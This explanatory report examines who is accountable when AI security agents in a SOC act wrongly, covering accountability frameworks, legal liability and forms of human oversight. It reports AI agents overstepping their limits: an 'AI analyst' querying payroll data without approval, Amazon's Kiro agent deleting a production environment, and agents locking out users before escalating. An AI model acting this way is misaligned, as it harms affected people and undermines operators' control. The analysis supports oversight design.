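6. Staff can override the agent through several channels, and rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule.
7. The company reports incidents to the relevant authority after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues call these conditions a "Mitigation Safe Harbor", but say that meeting them does not automatically give legal immunity. Agents limited to reversible actions need fewer controls, and advisory agents need none of the seven.

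#### How much of the evidence survives

Evidence completeness is the share of required records that are available when an incident happens. Kang and colleagues set the default pass mark at 0.95. Their required records include the alert, the context, the model version, the policy version, confidence scores, the actions considered, the commands carried out, overrides, the state of updates and identifiers for the AI's components.

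If the ten items count equally, the thin record of the 02:14 suspension scores 0.1 because it contains only the command. The full record scores 0.6 because it lacks the confidence score, the rejected alternatives, the state of updates and the component identifiers. But if the score is a simple share, a company that needed 20 records could lose the one showing what the agent had read and still pass.

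### A server isolated during a migration

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical failures. For each, they identify the control state, compare the action with the envelope, review each party's evidence, check the due-care conditions and propose repairs.

In one scenario, staff carry out an approved bulk migration that causes a burst of file renaming on a critical application server. An agent detects the burst and, because ransomware can also cause such a burst, isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the application's service principal. The isolation disrupts a service that customers use.

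The scenario passes the checks on evidence, override speed and rollback, but the action falls outside the envelope because the agent had no information about the migration window. Kang and colleagues trace this gap to three parties. The company hadn't given the agent its schedule of changes, the supplier's product was sensitive to drift in its data feed, and the infrastructure provider was responsible for delivering usable logs. Tracing the gap partly to the logs is hard to reconcile with the scenario passing the evidence check.

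The agent would return to the advisory state whenever it lacks information about planned changes, and it would need two independent signs of ransomware before containment. After repeated false alarms on the same type of critical asset, it would lose its power to act alone.

They class the scenario as reversible, but they also list freezing a service principal on a critical workload as an example of a high-impact action. In the high-impact state, actions that affect identities or customer-facing systems need approval from two people. The scenario mentions no such approval, so under the stricter classification it would probably fail the check on human oversight too. The result depends heavily on who classifies the action and when.

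### A mass lockout after a clock fault

In the other scenario, a company lets a credential-protection agent revoke credentials across the organisation. Maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong, and because many login codes depend on the current time, valid codes start to fail. The agent treats the burst of failures as someone trying stolen passwords and locks out large numbers of legitimate users.

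Locking the accounts is a high-impact action, and the clock fault puts it outside the agent's operating envelope. It also fails the check on human oversight, because the agent escalated the case only after acting. Kang and colleagues find that the agent received no signal that maintenance was under way, nobody had tested it against clock drift, and nothing limited how many accounts it could lock. The lack of a maintenance signal counts as missing context, and the unlimited power to lock accounts counts as excess permission. A test with a wrong clock might have exposed both beforehand. The wrong verdict came after these failures, and a limit of, say, five accounts would have contained the damage even with the same verdict.

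They would remove organisation-wide revocation from the agent's powers. Any high-impact action on accounts would need approval from both the SOC supervisor and the person responsible for the identity system. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent would have to stop or only give advice. Milder measures, such as limiting sign-in attempts or asking for an extra login check, would still be available.

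### Calculating the accountability score

The framework combines three of its checks into a score:

```
L = α·[outside envelope] + β·(1 − P_int) + γ·[due care violated]
```

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. Whoever sets the policy chooses the weights α, β and γ, which can't be negative. A higher score indicates that the company using the agent is more accountable.

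The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. The weights are α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. The 02:14 row assumes that the company's envelope allowed the agent to suspend any staff account at night and that all the due-care conditions held.

| Incident | Outside envelope | P_int | Due care violated | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server migration | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.015 + 0 = 0.515 |
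| Mass lockout, no due-care violation | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.27 + 0 = 0.77 |
| Mass lockout, with a due-care violation | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.2 = 0.97 |
| 02:14 suspension | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 + 0.285 + 0 = 0.285 |

The mass lockout has two rows because Kang and colleagues mention only the first two terms when discussing it. However, the late escalation arguably violates the condition that people authorise high-impact actions in advance. If so, the third term should count too.

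Changing the weights can reverse the ranking. With α = 0.2, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, the migration scores 0.23 and the 02:14 suspension 0.57, so the suspension now looks worse. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and pass marks need calibration with data from real SOCs. Their two scenarios are worked examples, so they show that the framework can organise an investigation but not that its conclusions are correct.

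The company also writes the envelope that determines its score. The 02:14 suspension would fall outside the paper's example envelope because the finance account wasn't sandboxed and nobody was supervising, so the suspension's score would rise from 0.285 to 0.785 with the original weights. A company could lower its scores by declaring a very broad envelope. The condition on independent evaluation offers some protection, provided the evaluators both question the envelope and test the agent within it.

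The score covers only the deployer, the company that uses the agent. If a vendor's faulty update causes a wrongful isolation inside the envelope while an analyst is on duty, the score is close to zero. That may be fair to the company, but investigators need the table of roles and duties to find the vendor's part in the error. The score also has no term for the amount of harm. Because it applies to actions that an agent carries out, a real attack closed as a false alarm might never receive a score.

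### Wrongful containment by security tools

The publicly documented cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve conventional automation rather than agents built on language models. They are still useful for testing whether the same incident can be both "user error" and "agent error".

On 30 April 2026, Microsoft released a Defender update that classified legitimate root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware. Computers use root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender removed the certificates from some machines, and that some organisations mistook the alerts for real infections and rebuilt systems. Microsoft had written the detection in response to an incident involving other DigiCert certificates, but made it too broad. DigiCert's own statement,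 *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), also attributes the error to Microsoft's detection logic.

The vendor's update explains the missing certificates. The rebuilds also needed a human decision, so both "tool error" and "user error" could apply to them. But "user error" seems harsh. A decision can contribute to harm without being a fault, and the administrators had little time to check a certificate alert, which can indicate a serious compromise.

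According to Microsoft's service notice *EX1227432* (2026), an updated rule for detecting malicious links quarantined legitimate emails between 5 and 12 February 2026. The rule did what its text required and the customers had done nothing wrong, so the fault lay with the people at Microsoft who wrote and released the rule.

Customers may be unable to confirm such a fault alone. Mechdyne, an IT provider, describes a false alarm in which security software quarantined its clients' machines over a file from the software company N-able. Mechdyne kept the machines offline until N-able confirmed that the file was genuine. The false alarm started the outage and a human decision prolonged it, but that decision was reasonable given what Mechdyne knew.

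Enriquez describes a case from spring 2025 in which analysts misread a security tool's correct response. After an employee entered a password on a phishing site, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. CSO Online reports that analysts didn't realise these changes were automatic and took them for signs of an attacker spreading through the network, which led to an emergency escalation to security leaders. The analysts made the mistake, but the tool contributed to it because its actions weren't easy to recognise as its own.

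### The AI analyst and the payroll data

*When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes a large financial firm that introduced an "AI analyst" to search logs, summarise alerts and suggest responses. An audit later found that it had queried HR and payroll data during a phishing investigation, while trying to gather "full employee context". Nobody had approved that use. Patel doesn't name the firm or cite any document, so the anecdote is weak evidence of how often such things happen.

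Patel blames a vague prompt and overly broad access. Both are human faults, but the agent also appears to have treated payroll data as relevant to a phishing case. A careful analyst with the same access might have left it alone. The query would have failed if the firm had removed the access, and the agent wouldn't have made it if it had interpreted "context" more narrowly, so "user error" and "agent error" are both reasonable descriptions.

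Removing the access is the more reliable fix because it works no matter how the agent interprets its next prompt. That is a reason to correct the permission first, but the agent's judgement may still have been faulty.

Patel notes that many organisations don't record whether AI suggested a step, a person started it or it was fully automatic. Labels such as "AI executed automatically" would help investigators tell these apart, and might have prevented the analysts' emergency in the 2025 Defender case.

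### Amazon's coding agent

In 2026, Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed publicly about an outage involving Kiro, a coding agent. Kiro isn't a security agent, but the dispute depends on whether a user's error rules out an error by the agent.

Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes in mid-December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and one system was down for 13 hours. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

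Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event briefly interrupted one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of its 39 regions. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon's argument has roughly this form:

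1. A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected.
2. The same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand.
3. So the error was the user's and not the AI's.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They show that the permission was dangerous no matter who held it, but not that another tool or person would have chosen to delete the environment. If Kiro made that choice, as the newspaper's sources say, either a narrower permission or a better choice could have prevented the outage. Amazon's rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

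"User error" is also ambiguous, since the user could be the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever set up the role that gave the engineer too much access. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so a record of what Kiro displayed and what the engineer approved would help, but neither side has published one. Amazon did add mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests it considered the lack of a second check part of the problem.

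Attributing an error to the agent has problems too. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an incident-database entry with AI-generated text, refers to a malfunction and "unauthorized changes" by Kiro. If Kiro had its operator's permissions, the access system had authorised the changes, even if no person had intended them. The word "malfunction" also leaves out the engineers who let Kiro work without a second approval.

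Amazon used the same defence in March 2026, after outages at its online shop. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". Yet by Amazon's own account, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have too wide an effect. The AI tool's advice was therefore one of several contributing causes.

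Fortune (2026) cites reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. The deletion may have corrected an exaggeration, since Amazon says none of the outages involved AI-written code. But if the company files the wiki case only as user error, anyone who later searches its records for mistakes involving AI advice will miss it.

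## Who is accountable and who is liable

Finding the faults behind the 02:14 suspension doesn't settle who is responsible for it. "Responsible" can mean that somebody caused the harm, had the job of preventing it, has to account for it or has to pay for it, and these can be four different parties. Suppose the company had assigned a detection engineer to connect new data sources, including the travel-booking system, to the SIEM.

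| Sense of "responsible" | Question | Party in the 02:14 case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | What locked the employee out? | The agent, which suspended the account |
| Having a task | Whose job was it to supply the missing data? | The detection engineer |
| Being accountable | Who must explain the decision and face judgement? | The SOC manager, who gave the agent the power to suspend people |
| Being liable | Who must pay? | The company, which owes the supplier a late fee |

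The company owes the fee because it promised to pay by a certain date, and the promise holds even if nobody was at fault. The SOC manager may give an explanation that satisfies everyone and face no penalty. The engineer assigned the task didn't necessarily neglect it, because the department that owns the travel data may have refused the engineer's request for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and focusing on who must compensate leaves out much of what makes responsibility useful. For example, paying the supplier's late fee wouldn't explain why the lockout happened.

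### Why the agent cannot answer

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about European government, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

A security agent appears to meet several of these conditions. The head of security can question `soc-agent-07`, read its reasons and judge them inadequate. Disabling the agent looks like a consequence. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions as a consequence, so restoring the employee's account might qualify too.

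The agent lacks the obligation that Bovens requires of an accountable actor, who must feel obliged to come forward and not be free to give whatever account they like. The agent explains its actions because it is instructed to, and if someone deletes that instruction, it breaches no duty by staying silent. Disabling the agent is also a weak consequence. Microsoft notes that re-enabling a disabled agent identity restores its access, so the agent can resume work with the same permissions.

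Bovens accepts organisations as actors, even though a company, like an agent, has no feelings. A company can own money, sign contracts and appear in court through its directors. A fine reduces what it can spend, which gives people inside it a reason to change their conduct. An agent identity has no comparable standing, and any money spent on its behalf belongs to somebody else.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. The full record of the 02:14 suspension would make the decision transparent, but it wouldn't make anyone accountable unless someone had the job of reading it and asking questions. Permission limits and stop switches don't create accountability either, because they control what the agent does without requiring anyone to explain it.

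The company may have to satisfy several forums, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes", and a good answer to one can be useless to the others. The employee's manager wants to know whether the lockout will happen again, an auditor wants to see who approved the permission, and a court would ask whether the company broke a legal duty.

### The responsibility gap

If the agent can't answer, perhaps no person can fairly answer either. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper on machines that learn, argues for that conclusion in these steps:

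1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator has it while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if a flaw makes it do something else.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules through contact with its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
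4. Therefore, nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions.
5. Therefore, it is unjust to hold anybody responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples resembles the lockout. A lift in an office tower learns from traffic and keeps adjusting its own settings. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer points out that the lift had changed its settings since leaving the factory. Learning by trial and error also requires some errors, so Matthias doesn't regard the mistake as a simple product flaw.

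A security agent built on a language model may learn less than the lift does. The company can keep the model and prompt fixed, although saved corrections may change the agent's behaviour. Even with everything fixed, nobody can reliably predict how the model will read a new combination of evidence, and two runs can differ. So the claim that nobody can predict each action still holds, though continuous learning isn't the main reason.

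#### Control before the event

Matthias looks for control too narrowly. The manager wasn't controlling the agent at 02:14, but the company had chosen to deploy it, which accounts it could suspend, and whether anyone would be on call. People can answer for a known risk without being able to predict each failure. A manager who leaves one analyst to watch five networks, for example, can't predict which alert the analyst will miss but should still answer for the staffing.

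Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts run near their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. That is true, but requiring a guarantee is too strict, since hardly anyone who runs a hospital, an airline or a SOC could provide one.

Matthias comes close to conceding the point in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this a different matter and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. A SOC usually has alternatives, such as an agent that only recommends, or one that asks for an extra login check before it suspends anyone. Matthias also includes economic reasons among those that make human supervision impossible. But a company that leaves the night shift empty to save money has chosen to do so and can explain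 why.

Being able to stop an agent is weaker evidence of control over it than making decisions about its deployment, because a stop button helps only if someone can use it in time. If night-time overrides rarely succeed, the button is a poor reason to blame whoever was nominally on call. The company exercised its real control months earlier, when it approved the agent's permissions and policy.

#### Blame, explanation and payment

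Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. A court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone there controlled the agent's decision, and a manager can owe an explanation without deserving blame. If his argument is right, nobody is to blame for certain actions, but someone may still have to explain them or compensate the people affected. Matthias describes how societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

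Some accidents will still be nobody's fault. An agent might have sensible limits and good tests and still fail in a way that no competent team would have foreseen. The 02:14 suspension is unlikely to be such a case, because a competent team would expect employees to travel and mistype passwords.

### Many hands and the nearest operator

Security teams are more likely to have too many partly responsible people than none. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, after the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. All four could arise after the lockout. The engineer, the manager and the vendor each contributed a little to it. The vendor could call the verdict an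 unavoidable model error, the manager could blame the agent, and the licence could exclude liability for the company's losses.

Staff turnover makes this worse. Bovens describes organisations as the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because people often leave before their rules take effect or visibly fail. If the person who wrote the night policy left in June, the people who relied on it in November may know only that it predates them.

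Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can deal with many hands:

- It can hold the organisation to account as a single actor. The supplier would do this, because it has no reason to care which employee wrote the policy.
- It can start at the top. The board would question the head of security, who would then question the SOC manager.
- It can hold any member accountable for the whole group. This is quick but usually unfair, since an analyst who was on holiday would answer for the lockout as fully as the manager.
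- It can judge each person by what that person contributed. Bovens considers this the most morally adequate approach, and it is also the one that most needs a good audit trail.

Without such records, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. In an automated system, a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

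Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged equipment involved. A front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times nevertheless read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

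Elish interprets the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, in a similar way. Elish chose the two accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it applies, and Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident there worse. Even so, a true statement about an operator's mistake can obscure the role of the people who designed the operator's screen and set the working conditions.

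A SOC can create the same conditions with an approval button. Suppose an agent sends an analyst 60 isolation requests in an eight-hour shift, or one every eight minutes. Each request shows the agent's summary but not the underlying evidence. The analyst approves all of them, and one of the isolations takes down an important server. The log will show the analyst's name next to the action, but it may not mention the manager who set the pace or the designer who left out the evidence.

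When an agent reuses a person's token, that person's name can appear in the log for an action they never approved. IBM's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, a marketing page for its identity products, warns that this shifts liability onto them. Strictly, a log entry doesn't transfer legal liability, but the person named may have to rebut it.

### Who should answer for an agent's mistake

Outsiders can reasonably start by holding the company that deployed the agent accountable. It chose the agent, set its permissions and benefits from its speed, and it will probably still be able to pay if a dispute lasts five years. Trent (2026), in *Don’t Anoint the Agents*, a blog post on AI in security, writes, "Delegating a task to an agent does not delegate the accountability." But Trent also wants accountability to be traced to a named person, a team and the owner of the control that failed.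 If only the company is held accountable, it can apologise and pay while the people who approved a reckless permission carry on as before.

The sponsor is usually the easiest individual to find, because their name is in the agent's identity record. A sponsor can disable the agent and should have known what it was for. However, the sponsor may have inherited the role automatically when a colleague left, and may have no say over the prompt, the night policy or the staffing budget. Holding such a sponsor to account for every suspension would only shift the blame from the analyst to another person with little control over the agent.

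Whoever wrote the `night-containment v3` policy made a more specific decision, which was to let the agent suspend people without approval. They made it during office hours and had time to consult others, which is a strong reason to ask them for an explanation. It is a weaker reason to blame them, because they may have written what senior managers asked for, using the vendor's description of the agent.

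Professionals should answer for their judgement, and an analyst who approves an agent's action is the last person who can prevent it. However, the analyst should be held accountable for the approval only if they had the evidence, enough time and real freedom to refuse. No analyst approved the 02:14 suspension, so it would make no sense to blame the analyst on the next morning's shift.

Vendors know things that their customers can't easily discover, such as how a model behaved in testing and which errors other customers have reported. A vendor can also repair a defect for everyone at once. A vendor that knew its agent tended to mistake travellers for thieves and didn't tell its customers has much to account for. But the vendor can't connect a customer's travel system to the agent or determine who in the finance department has payments due. A customer that gives a triage agent power over every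 staff account creates a risk that the vendor may not know about.

A managed security provider may run the agent for a customer that has no SOC of its own. The customer pays for expertise and night cover, so it can reasonably ask why the provider took six hours to notice a bad suspension. The provider's answer will depend on the contract. The provider may have asked for access to travel data and been turned down, or the customer may have insisted on automatic containment to meet a response target. Kang and colleagues' table of roles and duties would help because it lists each party's authority beside its duties.

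In the 02:14 case, the company should answer to the employee and the supplier, and the SOC manager should answer to the head of security. The manager gave the agent the power to suspend any staff account, including those of people who approve payments, with nobody watching it at night. If somebody else wrote the night policy, that person should explain why it made no exception for payment approvers. On these facts, the vendor has little to answer for.

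### A human owner for every agent

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose that every AI identity have a designated human owner "bearing genuine accountability". They would also cryptographically link each agent's identifier to its model version and configuration, which would make it harder to hold an owner to account for an agent that somebody else had changed. After an incident, the company would identify the agent, reconstruct its actions, look for governance failures and then assign accountability to a person and a level of the organisation.

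Their taxonomy of 37 risks includes "Human Oversight Nominalism", in which an organisation assigns oversight to people without equipping or enabling them to exercise it. A company could check for this by asking what an agent's named owner can do without anyone else's permission. The owner of `soc-agent-07` has some real control if they can narrow its permissions, stop it working at night and refuse a new model version, but none if they can only receive complaints about it.

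Companies have so many machine identities that it is tempting to assign owners in name only. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in company systems. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 staff would have about 80,000 machine identities, and if 100 people owned them, each would have about 800. Most of these identities are keys and service accounts rather than AI agents, so giving every agent an owner is less demanding than the ratio suggests. But a company that creates agents freely could soon have more than their owners can know anything about, so it would do better to limit how many high-impact agents one person may own.

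The proposal is sensible, but Kurtz and Krawiecka acknowledge that nobody has tested their implementation plan in long-term studies. One of their examples is also misleading. They attribute between $5.4 billion and $10 billion of losses in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to "a single ungoverned automated agent", but Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) describes a defective software update. Better testing of updates might have prevented the outage, but it isn't clear that assigning a human owner to each agent identity would have.

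### Legal liability for what an agent does

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Courts and legislatures can create that duty without resolving the philosophical argument about control. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

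If the supplier sued the finance employee's company in California, *AB 316* would bar the company from arguing in its defense that the agent had acted alone. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The supplier would still have to prove its claim, and the law lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The company could argue that the vendor's defect caused the lockout, or that nobody could have foreseen such a loss.

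The foreseeability exception restores part of Matthias's argument. A defendant can't simply blame the machine, but may be able to argue that no reasonable company would have expected it to act as it did. Courts will have to decide how specific that expectation must be. The argument will rarely help if a company need only foresee that its agent will sometimes lock out the wrong person, but it could help quite often if the company must foresee the particular chain of events. The more general standard seems more reasonable for an agent whose job is to lock people out, since wrongful lockouts are the most obvious risk of using it.

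#### The EU's revised product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it considers how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on the excuse that the product changed itself.

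The directive also gives vendors a reason to keep good records, because a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person under the directive.

These rules would do little to help anyone in the 02:14 case. Only individuals can claim, and the directive compensates them for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A supplier waiting to be paid has suffered none of these harms. The result might differ if a security agent wrongly isolated a hospital's equipment and a patient was harmed, because the patient could claim against the agent's manufacturer if the agent was defective.

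#### Duties of company directors

Another EU law, NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555), sets security duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and for managed security providers. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve measures against cyber risk and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must make it possible to hold those bodies liable if the organisation breaks the directive's rules on these measures.

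A board can still let an agent contain attacks, and directors don't need to approve each suspension. But if containment by an agent is a significant part of the company's defences, it is one of the measures the board must approve and oversee. A board that left everything to the SOC manager would be in a weak position after a serious failure. National laws determine individual directors' liability, and Article 20 by itself gives the locked-out employee no right to compensation.

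### Contracts and the CrowdStrike litigation

No court appears to have ruled yet on who is liable for a wrongful action by a security agent. The closest large dispute concerns conventional security software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update to its Falcon product, and the resulting outage led Delta Air Lines to cancel about 7,000 flights. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Fulton County, Georgia, on 25 October 2024, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* in CrowdStrike's financial disclosures. CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day and blamed Delta's negligence for the number of cancellations, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

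Delta alleged gross negligence, a much more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the airline accused CrowdStrike of releasing the update "without minimal testing", not rolling it out in stages, and installing it on Delta's computers without the airline's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the slow recovery on Delta's outdated systems and said the airline had refused offers of help.

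On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Reuters reported that Delta could pursue much of its suit, while Transportation Today ran the headline *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Both descriptions can be fair, because a claim can go ahead even if most of the damages sought can't be recovered. Transportation Today read the ruling as suggesting that the companies' contract would cap any damages, probably at less than $10 million, which is under 2% of the $500 million Delta had sought.

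The judge didn't find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. Transportation Today explains that a Georgia court can dismiss a complaint at that stage only if it is certain that no claim is possible. There appears to have been no public verdict or settlement since, so the ruling is only modest evidence of how the case will end.

The trespass claim is relevant to security agents because it concerns authority. Delta had chosen to run Falcon but denied agreeing to this update. Similarly, the finance employee's company had given its agent only a general power to suspend accounts, so a dispute over a particular suspension may depend on how much that permission covered. A customer that wants to approve changes to a vendor's agent should therefore say so in the contract and check that the product allows it.

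Kolochenko, a commentator quoted by Security Management, says that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, so a customer who sues may win a "nominal victory" that costs more than it brings in. Caps have a reasonable purpose, since one bad update can hit thousands of customers on the same day, and a vendor that had to cover every loss might charge far more or go out of business. But they leave the customer with most of the loss, even when the vendor made the mistake and only the vendor could have prevented it.

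People who have no contract with a vendor may recover nothing from it. A US district court dismissed a class action against CrowdStrike over the disruption to air travel, ruling that federal airline law overrode the state-law claims. CrowdStrike quoted the order in a statement welcoming the decision. The same outage also led to a US government investigation into Delta's own conduct, which iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports has ended.

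Insurance may not cover the losses either. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer has refused to cover United Airlines' losses from the outage, telling a federal court in Illinois that third parties have already compensated the airline in full. The court may reject that argument. A company that lets an agent suspend accounts should ask its insurer whether the policy covers a wrongful lockout when no attacker was involved, and get the answer in writing before it needs to make a claim.

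## What counts as human oversight and what the rules require

Nobody was watching `soc-agent-07` at 02:14, but the SOC manager had the power to disable it, and an analyst restored the employee's account in the morning. The company could call either the manager's power or the analyst's action human oversight. Whether that is fair depends on what the person knew, what they could do and how much time they had.

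### Approval, live supervision and later review

Under approval, the agent proposes an action and can't carry it out until a person agrees. Under live supervision, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can stop it. Under later review, a person examines the finished action and corrects it if necessary.

| Form | The person must know | The person must be able to | The person needs time to |
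|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | What the agent wants to do, on what evidence, and what else the action could break | Open the evidence, refuse, or choose a milder action | Check each request before the attack spreads |
| Live supervision | What the agent is doing now and what it should be doing | Halt the agent at once and leave systems in a safe state | Watch, notice a problem and intervene before the harm is done |
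| Later review | What the agent did, what it had read and what happened next | Reverse the action, inform the people affected and restrict the agent | Review the action while a reversal still helps |

The night policy didn't require approval for the 02:14 suspension. Live supervision was formally in place but ineffective, because the intervention probability (the chance that a qualified person could override the agent in time) was close to zero. A review took place only because the employee phoned, and a wrongly closed alert would not have prompted such a call.

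### Four actions and three tiers

Vallabhaneni and colleagues' SENTINEL-RL design sorts a security agent's actions into tiers. In Tier 1, the agent gathers information by itself and the system logs what it does. In Tier 2, reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, runs automatically once a second AI agent, the critic, has validated the reasoning. Tier 3 covers high-stakes actions, such as disconnecting a machine, which an analyst must first approve by clicking a button.

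The table applies these tiers to four common actions. The last column is a suggestion and doesn't come from the paper.

| Action | Tier in SENTINEL-RL | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | 1 | Later review, to check that the agent reads only what it needs |
| Quarantining an email | 2 | Later review on the same day, since the recipient may be waiting for the email |
| Suspending an account | Not assigned | Prompt review for most accounts; approval where a lockout does serious harm at once |
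| Shutting a network segment | 3 | Approval by someone who knows what depends on the segment |

The paper isn't consistent about Tier 2. Elsewhere, Vallabhaneni and colleagues write that the system can't change any infrastructure until a person approves, which would leave few containment actions for Tier 2. A company that copies the design has to decide which rule to follow.

Tier 3 actions are described as irreversible, but staff can usually reconnect a machine in minutes. Disconnecting a machine, like suspending an account, is serious because of the harm done before staff reverse it. The harm from a suspension depends on whose account it is. Locking out an intern overnight may do no harm, but locking out the only administrator who can reverse the agent's actions could be disastrous.

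### The permissions a reviewer needs

Microsoft advises companies that use its Security Alert Triage Agent to give the group monitoring it permissions at least equal to the agent's. The agent can read the full text of an email that an employee has reported as phishing, and an analyst who can see only the sender and subject line can't tell whether the agent's verdict was right.

Microsoft applies the same rule to anyone who wants to view the agent's results or teach it through feedback. Rejecting feedback requires a higher role, Security Administrator. An analyst who notices bad feedback from a colleague may therefore have to ask someone with that role to reject it.

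Giving reviewers the same permissions as the agent is risky when the agent has broad powers. If every reviewer of `soc-agent-07` could suspend any staff account, anyone who stole one reviewer's password could do so too. It would be safer to let reviewers see everything the agent saw and reverse everything it did, but not start the same actions. If the company is uncomfortable giving reviewers even that much access, the agent probably has too much access as well.

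### The case for approving every serious action

The argument for approval runs roughly as follows:

1. A security agent will sometimes choose a harmful action on evidence that looks convincing.
2. A person who checks the action beforehand will catch some of these mistakes.
3. The check costs a few minutes, while a wrongful containment can cost far more.
4. So a person should approve every serious action.

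Approval also creates a record of who decided on this particular suspension, which the 02:14 case lacks. The argument is strong for rare, drastic actions, but weaker when a few minutes' delay is harmful or the person approving has stopped checking.

#### Attacks that outrun approval

CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* puts the average "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another, at 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2024. The fastest was 51 seconds. An analyst on duty could approve isolating a machine well within 48 minutes, but hardly anyone could review the evidence and decide within 51 seconds. At night, the request might wait for hours.

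Some published response times exclude the time a person takes to decide. The abstract of the SENTINEL-RL paper gives a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that includes human approval, but the stages that Vallabhaneni and colleagues timed end when a recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. More than half of the 6.3 seconds is spent writing an explanation that the analyst would still have to read before deciding.

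#### Queues that produce routine consent

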